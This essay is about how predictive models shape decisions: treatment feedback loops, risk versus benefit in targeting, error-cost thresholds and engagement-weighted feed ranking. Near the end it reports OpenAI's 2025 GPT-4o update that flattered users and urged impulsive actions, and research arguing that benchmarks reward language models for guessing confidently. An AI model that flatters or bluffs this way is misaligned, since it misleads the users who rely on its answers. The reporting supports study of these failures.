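In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It decides to keep treating the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

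Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without. When the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. When it stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

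The reverse can happen too. If a model finds people at high risk of a heart attack and a drug lowers their risk to everyone else's, the AUC falls to 0.5. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients of whom only 20 per cent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients whose outcomes do not depend on it. Good calibration at both times, which would normally reassure the hospital, therefore means that the model has made no difference to outcomes.

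These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. They show that such harm is possible, and simulations suggest that it does not require extreme treatment effects, but neither shows how often it happens. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

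Acting on a prediction can also prevent a hospital from learning that the prediction was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Under the rule, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival, which might exclude people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's records will not show it, because no patients below the cut-off will have received the treatment. To find out, the hospital would have to keep offering ECMO to some of these patients.

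## When predicting who is at risk does not address the cause

A county that accounts for its own past decisions can estimate what would happen to each family without help. That tells it who is at risk, but not who would benefit from help or what causes the risk. Organizations often build a model of risk and then use it as if it also showed the other two.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

For some decisions, a prediction is enough. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) imagine two policymakers. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. This policymaker needs only a forecast, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain.

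Let $X_0$ be the decision, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi(X_0,Y)$ the payoff. The value of doing slightly more of $X_0$ is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term $\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)$ is the direct payoff from the action. It depends on $Y$, so evaluating it requires predicting $Y$. The factor $\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$ is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. If that effect is zero, the decision is a pure prediction problem.

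Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement in Medicare. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good for someone who dies within the year. They left out deaths in the first month, because the surgery itself may have caused some of them. Over the next eleven months, 4.2 per cent of all patients died, compared with 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk avoided 10,512 futile operations a year, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year. Signs of need, such as visits to a doctor about joint pain, did not vary significantly with risk, which suggests that the riskiest patients did not have more to gain from surgery than others.

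Kleinberg and colleagues also give the example of predicting which young people are at highest risk, so that a programme can help them. This example seems to fail their own test, because such a programme is meant to change what happens to the young people, which makes it more like a rain dance than an umbrella.

### One place, two people

Suppose a college has one place on a tutoring programme. Student A has a 90 per cent risk of failing the year, which tutoring would reduce to 88 per cent. Student B has a 50 per cent risk, which tutoring would reduce to 20 per cent. If the college ranks students by risk, A gets the place. But tutoring a hundred students like A would prevent 2 failures, while tutoring a hundred like B would prevent 30. If the college wants to prevent as many failures as possible, B is the better choice, even though both risk predictions are correct.

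Ranking by risk works when the people at highest risk also gain the most from the intervention. If tutoring cut everyone's risk by 40 per cent, A's would fall by 36 points and B's by only 20, so A should get the place. Detention before trial is close to an extreme case because it prevents nearly all crime outside the jail, and so removes the most risk from the people who have the most. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that courts use the same scores to choose people for supervised release, which ranges from electronic monitoring to counselling. The effects of supervised release are much less certain, so a ranking that is good for detention could be a poor one for supervised release.

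Neither A's risk nor B's explains why students fail. Perhaps both often miss the first class because the only bus arrives after it has started. Moving the class might take 20 points off each risk without using up the place. A risk model could easily miss this. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) defines the prediction value of a measurement $M$ as

$$V^{\text{predict}}(M)=-E\bigl[\ell(h_M^*(M),Y)\bigr]$$

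where $h_M^*$ is the best predictor that uses $M$ and $\ell$ is its error. If every student depends on the same bus, recording that fact does nothing to separate those who will fail from those who will pass. It adds no prediction value, although the bus may be the cause most worth removing.

### Reminders to renew financial aid

Institutions rarely know how much each person would gain from help, so many of them help the people at highest risk, hoping that those people will benefit most. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) tested this approach in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, using two randomized trials with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. Some students received extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid by a June deadline. The reminders raised on-time renewal from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017 and from 38 to 50 per cent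 in 2018.

Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened in 2017 if the university had sent reminders to only half the students. They could do this because the reminders had been assigned at random, so every kind of student had a comparison group.

| Students who get the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to renew without one | Less than a third |
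| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects, by a flexible model | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, by a simple model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked worse than choosing students at random. This is probably because a text message is a weak intervention that works on people who were already close to filing. Reminders also had less effect on students who had dropped out during the year.

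The simple model assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same factor. If it raises the odds by 35 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of renewing becomes 13 per cent, a 50 per cent chance becomes 57, and a 90 per cent chance becomes 92. Students in the middle gain most, and the best policy put them first and the least likely last. The flexible model, which searched the data for groups with different effects, did worse because its estimates were noisy. Predicted risk was therefore useful, but only once an experiment had shown how it related to benefit. Before the trial, there were equally sensible arguments for starting with the least likely students and for starting with the most likely.

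The choice of whom to target hardly matters for reminders. They are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no evidence that they discouraged anyone, so a university could send them to everybody. The choice matters more when help is scarce or expensive. Athey and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ascarza in which a customer retention programme did considerably worse when it targeted the customers most likely to leave than when it targeted those it would influence most. The company that gave its staff a ranked list of customers at risk of cancelling may have had the same problem.

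### The case for helping the worst-off

Preventing the most failures is only one possible aim. Anti-poverty programmes usually try to reach the poorest, and Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) examine how much benefit this gives up in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. They studied 4,749 households in rural Kenya eligible for cash from the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded. For each household, they predicted how poor it would be without the money and how much the money would help.

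The half of households predicted to be poorest consumed 45 per cent less per person than the half predicted to gain the most from the cash. But the cash raised consumption 64 per cent more in the half predicted to gain the most. Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households had more working-age adults and may have been able to spare someone for a risky but profitable venture.

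The family that would gain more isn't always the one that should get the money, because an extra dollar usually matters more to a poorer family. Economists often allow for this by measuring a gain roughly as a percentage of what a family already has. Suppose one family lives on $1 a day and would gain 20 cents, while another lives on $2 and would gain 50. The gains are 20 and 25 per cent, so the better-off family comes first. If it would gain only 30 cents, or 15 per cent, the poorer family comes first. Haushofer and colleagues used a related rule and found that a planner would choose at least as many households from the half with the largest gains as from the poorest half. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

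Food security was an exception, because the poorest households gained more on the index used to measure it. Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to how the index works. Every household got the same sum, and the index seems to capture food per person, so larger households show smaller gains. When the researchers used total food consumption instead, the conflict between poverty and gains returned. Their explanation may be right, but a government that wants every child to have enough to eat might reasonably prefer the index.

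There are good reasons to serve the worst-off even when they gain less. Liu and colleagues note that doing so fits common ideas of need and desert, but they want institutions to state this aim openly so that people can debate it. Stating it also shows how strongly an institution must prefer helping the worst-off to justify the choice. In the tutoring example, A should come first only if preventing A's failure is worth more than 15 times as much as preventing B's.

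Ranking by benefit can also disadvantage people because of the obstacles they face. Haushofer and colleagues mention households headed by women, migrants and minorities, who may lack the market opportunities that let others put cash to good use. They suggest giving cash to those who would gain most from it while other programmes remove the barriers that hold back the most deprived. Without those other programmes, the people with the worst obstacles get nothing.

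### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States, at about 90 per cent, but also some of the widest gaps between groups. In 2019–20, over 94 per cent of white students graduated on time, compared with 75 per cent of Black students. In 2012 the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System to help close these gaps. The system uses more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the student's chance of graduating on time and label them low, moderate or high risk. About 11 per cent are labelled high risk, and the department recommends that schools attend to them first.

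Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using the records of roughly 215,000 students. The predictions were fairly good, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk students.

The scores were too pessimistic, however, especially for white students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80 per cent, the predicted rate was about 35 per cent for white students and about 60 per cent for others. This is a serious fault in a system meant to narrow racial gaps, because a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached white students before other students who were equally likely to drop out.

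To find out whether the labels helped students, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of a cut-off. A student whose adjusted score is slightly below 0.785 gets the high-risk label, and one slightly above it gets the moderate label. The two are otherwise almost alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is evidence of the label's effect. The high-risk label appeared to raise on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The method also provides little evidence about students far from the cut-off, and it compares one label with another rather than with having no system.

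Perdomo and colleagues describe a similarly discouraging trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as a school's size, its average maths score and the district's median income. Among the 11 per cent of students each model ranked least likely to graduate, 61 per cent graduated in the full model's group and 68 per cent in the school-level model's group. They argue that this difference hardly matters, because neither rate is near 100 per cent, so a programme that raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage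 points can do so in either group.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the programme works equally well for both groups, which the financial-aid trials show can be false. Here a difference in effect might favour the school-level model. The students it picked had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think they may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating. However, the model misses struggling students in good schools. It left about 10 per cent of the students in the test out of its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating.

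The school-level data also suggested where to look for causes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. About 70 per cent of students at these schools graduated, and over 90 per cent qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Raising these schools' graduation rates to the state average would cut their dropouts by two thirds and the state's by about 7 per cent. Raising every high-risk student's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points would cut the state's dropouts by about 5 per cent. However, raising a school's graduation rate by 20 points is far harder than labelling its students by risk.

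Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the state can already find the students who need help but lacks interventions that reliably change their lives. Focusing on schools rather than individual students widens the choice of interventions to include smaller classes and better buildings, which cannot be provided to one student alone. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable".

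These predictions do not identify the cause of dropout. School-level facts could predict dropout because the schools are short of money, or because families with housing, health or work problems live near the same schools. Both explanations fit the predictions, but they call for different remedies. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Perdomo and colleagues present their results as support for the view that dropout is "structurally determined". The results make it harder to blame individual students, but they do not show which part of the structure to change. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying their results to very different places, such as New York City.

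### A better model or more places

A school that knows roughly who needs help can spend extra money on a better predictive model or on another counsellor. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the benefits of these two options. In its model, a planner predicts how much each person would gain from help and gives it to the share $\alpha$ of people with the largest predicted gains. The prediction-access ratio is the extra welfare from slightly expanding access, divided by the extra welfare from slightly improving the predictions.

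If gains follow a normal distribution in a linear model, the ratio is roughly

$$\frac{\gamma_s}{\alpha}$$

where $\gamma_s^2$ is the share of the variation in gains that the predictions explain. With 9 per cent explained and places for 5 per cent of people, the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6. More places are then the better buy unless they cost over six times as much as an equally small step in prediction. When the gain is all or nothing, such as finding a job or not, Perdomo uses a probit model, in which a person gains if a hidden score is above zero. The ratio becomes $\gamma_t/\alpha^{1/\gamma_t^2}$, where $\gamma_t^2$ is the share of variation in that score left unexplained. The same numbers now give about 26.

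If most people would benefit and few get help, the next person in the queue will probably benefit too. The result therefore doesn't cover treatments that harm many people, such as invasive medical tests, where a good prediction also protects people from treatment they shouldn't have. It also assumes the planner knows the costs and has the right kind of model.

Perdomo's planner predicts gains. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study an office that only wants to find people in trouble. It can screen a share $\alpha$ of the population and wants to reach the worst-off share $\beta$. In their basic model, the proportion of the worst-off that it finds is

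$$V=\frac{\Phi_2\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\Phi^{-1}(\beta);\rho\bigr)}{\beta},\qquad \rho=\sqrt{R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a cut-off on the normal curve, and $\Phi_2$ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ both fall below their cut-offs. Suppose the office screens 20 per cent of people to find the worst-off 20 per cent. With an $R^2$ of 0.25, it finds 44 per cent of them. Raising $R^2$ to 0.45, a large improvement for a social prediction, increases the share found to 54 per cent. Keeping $R^2$ at 0.25 but screening 40 per cent of people increases it to 69 per cent.

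Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that a small expansion in screening capacity helps more than an equally small improvement in $R^2$ over a wide middle range. This range includes most cases where $R^2$ is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office screens no more people than it wants to reach. Prediction matters most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variance in outcomes, which is why they call it a "first and last-mile effort".

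Their data on German jobseekers fit this pattern. A model that predicted how long people would stay unemployed had an $R^2$ of 0.15. If an employment office used the model to screen a quarter of new jobseekers, it would find 56 per cent of those who went on to be out of work for over a year. To find three quarters of them, it would have to screen about 40 per cent of all jobseekers. Using a decision tree four levels deep, which fits on a sheet of paper, reduced the share found by 1 to 8 per cent. An office could make up that difference by screening a few more people, and its caseworkers could follow the tree.

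These formulas compare steps of equal size, so an office still has to work out what each step would cost. They also assume that the help is useful. If Wisconsin's labels had no effect because schools had nothing useful to offer the students, labelling twice as many students would have no effect either.

### Who has to justify the model

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine automated decision-making that uses machine learning to predict individuals' futures. They argue that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids a set of common flaws.

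Wang and colleagues make seven objections to systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target may not match what people care about, and the training data may not match the place where an institution uses the model. Many social outcomes are hard to predict. Accuracy can differ between groups in ways that technical fixes do not remove. People have little chance to contest a decision, and although a proper appeals process would help, it would use up some of the savings that made the system attractive. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents, Wang and colleagues concluded in the 2024 version of their work that such systems fail "on their own terms", which is a stronger charge than saying they conflict with somebody else's values.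 *AI cannot predict the future*, a summary of the work, offers 27 questions that campaigners can put to developers, or that developers can use to check their own systems.

Some systems seem to deliver what they promise. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They divided the benefit to people by the net cost to the government, and the result was infinite for each algorithm, meaning that the benefits came at no net cost. They still recommend more research and careful evaluation rather than automatic expansion. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce both crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They add that such gains require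 clarity about how predictions lead to decisions and what counts as a payoff. Wang and colleagues ask developers for something similar. Bail also suits prediction unusually well because, as noted above, detention removes most of the risk that the model predicts.

A stronger reply is that a city with too few homes must still choose who gets one, even if it refuses to use a model. Liu and colleagues point out that the alternative may be first come, first served, or whatever each caseworker thinks best. Neither is more legitimate than a model by default. It would be fairer to require evidence of what both the model and the existing practice do for people.

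Liu and colleagues propose that a project's standard setup include the decision and its outcome as well as the prediction. Before training a model, a team would trace how a score will change someone's decision and how that decision will affect people's lives, and only then choose between predicting risk and predicting benefit. The team would judge the system by its effect on people, compared with what the organization would do without it, and would weigh the full cost of running it against other uses of the money. They cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising scheme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole scheme, so it cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the advice.

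The effects of an intervention are harder to estimate than risks, as the noisy results for student reminders show, and staff may not act on the estimates. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, randomly chosen caseworkers could see which job programme would probably help each client most, but they largely ignored this information.

Estimates of benefit are also limited to comparing the options someone has thought to include. A perfect trial of tutoring in Wisconsin would identify the students who gain most from a tutor, but it would provide no evidence about smaller classes in the five worst-affected schools unless someone had already suspected class size was part of the problem.

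## How error costs, weights and feedback set a system's priorities

A school that can predict which students will fail, and has a tutor who can help, must still decide how high a student's risk has to be before it offers tutoring. That depends on how bad it would be to tutor a student who would have passed anyway, compared with missing one who will fail. The school makes this value judgement after choosing what to predict. Developers make other value judgements when they add several predictions into one score or train a system on people's reactions.

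### What a cut-off assumes

Suppose a failed year does 10 units of harm, and tutoring costs 1 unit and always prevents the failure. A false alarm means tutoring a student who would have passed anyway, which wastes 1 unit. A miss means leaving a student to fail, which costs a net 9, because the school saves the price of the tutoring. Write $c_{FP}$ for the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ for the cost of a miss, and $p$ for the probability that a student will fail without help. Tutoring risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and holding back risks a miss, with an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The school should therefore tutor when

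$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}<p\,c_{FN},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for offering tutoring is a predicted failure risk of 1/(1+9), or 10 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. The threshold also depends on how well tutoring works. If tutoring prevented only one failure in three, a miss would be about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would rise to 30 per cent.

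Classification software usually defaults to a threshold of 50 per cent. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which credits the rule above to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, notes that this threshold corresponds to equal costs. Suppose 100 students each have a 20 per cent risk of failing. Under the default, the school tutors none of them, 20 fail, and the misses cost 180 units. Tutoring all of them would have wasted only 80 units. Leaving the default in place treats a wasted tutoring place as being as bad as a failed year, though perhaps nobody at the school believes that.

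The usual measures of performance do not expose the problem. Plain accuracy corresponds to 0–1 loss, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023). By that measure, tutoring nobody is 80 per cent accurate and tutoring everybody 20 per cent. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it is the same wherever the school puts the cut-off.

One can also work backwards from a threshold to the error weights, since a threshold of $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. The hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival has in effect decided that denying it to one patient it would have saved is as bad as giving it to nine who die anyway. Doctors may think nine is too many or too few, but they can argue about the number once they have seen it, and decision analysts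 have methods for eliciting such weights from people.

The rule needs probabilities that match real frequencies, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank cases correctly are not enough. If 100 students each have a stated risk of 20 per cent but only 5 of them would fail, a school with a 10 per cent threshold will tutor all 100 and waste 95 units to avoid misses that would have cost 45. A team can work around poor calibration by trying many thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost, but it still has to specify the cost of each error. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also objects that traditional cost-sensitive methods force a decision in every case, when abstaining on doubtful cases may be safer.

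The two costs also often fall on different people. The school pays for the tutor and the student suffers the consequences of a failed year, so a school that considers only its own budget will set a higher threshold than its students would.

### Ranking posts by engagement

A social media company has to pick a few hundred posts for each user out of millions. Its broad goal is to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal is no help in deciding which post to show someone next. Companies therefore predict what the user will do with each post and rank by a weighted sum:

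$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,\Pr(\text{the user takes action }k)$$

In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of action, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The ranking depends as much on the weights given to these actions as on the predictions. Twitter, now called X, has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. For an insulting political post, the chances are 4 per cent and 1 per cent. If a reply counts the same as a like, the photo scores higher, by 0.201 to 0.05. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the political post scores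 higher, by 0.31 to 0.227.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of such ranking by auditing Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told to treat the two sets differently. The newest tweets served as a baseline, since people who see angry tweets may have chosen to follow angry accounts.

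The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological set of newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the participant's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left participants feeling worse about those opponents. Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological set, by 0.18.

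The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by these answers, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. The new feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers then added an aim that the users' answers did not supply, by breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random. This reduced hostility sharply without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

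This exploratory exercise used a small pool of tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

Epstein and colleagues offer a more specific diagnosis. They compared the values that 715 American users of X professed in autumn 2024 with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not, with a correlation of −0.15. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats tended slightly to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps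 because people reply to argue. If so, giving replies a heavy weight would fill the feed with posts that people want to argue about. This explanation is plausible, but replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions in the analysis, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

One objection to blaming engagement is that economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, partly because people may give a surveyor the answer that sounds best. A user who says they do not want political quarrels and then reads them for an hour may be hiding a taste for them, in which case the algorithm is not at fault. The audit shows that what users say and what they do differ, but it cannot settle which reflects their real preference, so someone has to decide which should count.

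It is also unclear whether the harm lasts. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over up to three months. Those experiments could not measure how ranking changes what people write.

A company funded by advertising could reply that it never meant engagement to be a proxy for users' considered wishes. For such a company, as for a hospital that wants to forecast its bills, the convenient measure may be close to the real goal, and the dispute is over whose goal the system should serve. The company's goal and users' wishes may also conflict less than they appear to. Experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention, and in another study, moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked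 and shared posts.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

Chatbots also learn from feedback. After training a language model on a large body of text, developers commonly improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developers choose the signals and how much weight each one gets.

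On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

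OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2 on user ratings and 0.8 on the primary signal, the frank response scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering one scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The order changes when the weight on user ratings passes about 0.43. Below that, the frank response still ranks first, so a team could raise the weight several times and see nothing wrong.

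The checks before release had much the same fault as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use suggested that people liked it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

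OpenAI's diagnosis is tentative. The company calls it an "early assessment" and says that each of several changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, may have played a part. It reports no experiment in which it removed only the user ratings. A few days earlier it had given a simpler explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Ratings collected a month later might help if the problem was short-term feedback, whereas the company could keep the same ratings and give them less weight if the problem was the balance between signals.

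Removing the thumbs ratings might not have been enough. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, people paid to compare responses also prefer ones that agree with them. The thumbs ratings are also useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The decision to release the update was arguably a root cause too. If OpenAI had let testers' doubts stop a release, the public might never have received the flattering version, even with the same training. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, because it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good.

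Even with perfect measurements, it would be hard to decide how agreeable a chatbot should be. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the announcement quoted in the forum thread, says that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. One person may want encouragement after losing a job, while another wants the same model to criticize a business plan.

### Tests that reward guessing

Researchers call it hallucination when a language model confidently states a falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

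Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can't infer it and must have seen it in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

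Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not happen enough because the best-known tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. On such a test, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than admitting ignorance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One admits ignorance on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers.

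Their remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold $t$ in the instructions. Answering then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent requires 3 and 90 per cent requires 9. The paper's figure of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold is an error. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model's score in the example falls from 64 to 28.

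This is the earlier rule for false alarms and misses in another form. The penalty is $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a right one, so the threshold formula gives $t$. Right-or-wrong grading sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, so the threshold is also zero.

The right threshold $t$ depends on the use, since a person stuck on a crossword may welcome a guess that is probably wrong, but a nurse checking a dose would not. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but they think this is impractical because harm varies so much between applications. They prefer to state the threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. They also admit that their scheme ignores how serious an error is, so a wrong birthday and a wrong dose lose the same number of points.

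The argument shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but not how far the pursuit of scores has shaped any real model, and there are rival explanations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on their ratings could learn to bluff even if every public test penalized wrong answers. Hallucination and flattery would then partly share a cause, which new grading rules for tests would not remove.

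Another objection is that no grading rule can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The two groups seem to define hallucination differently, since Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer, which presumably includes "I don't know". A penalty also works only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Larger models have some ability to do this, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but reinforcement learning can weaken it.

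Recent language models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares language models, reports these rates in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The October figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
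| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

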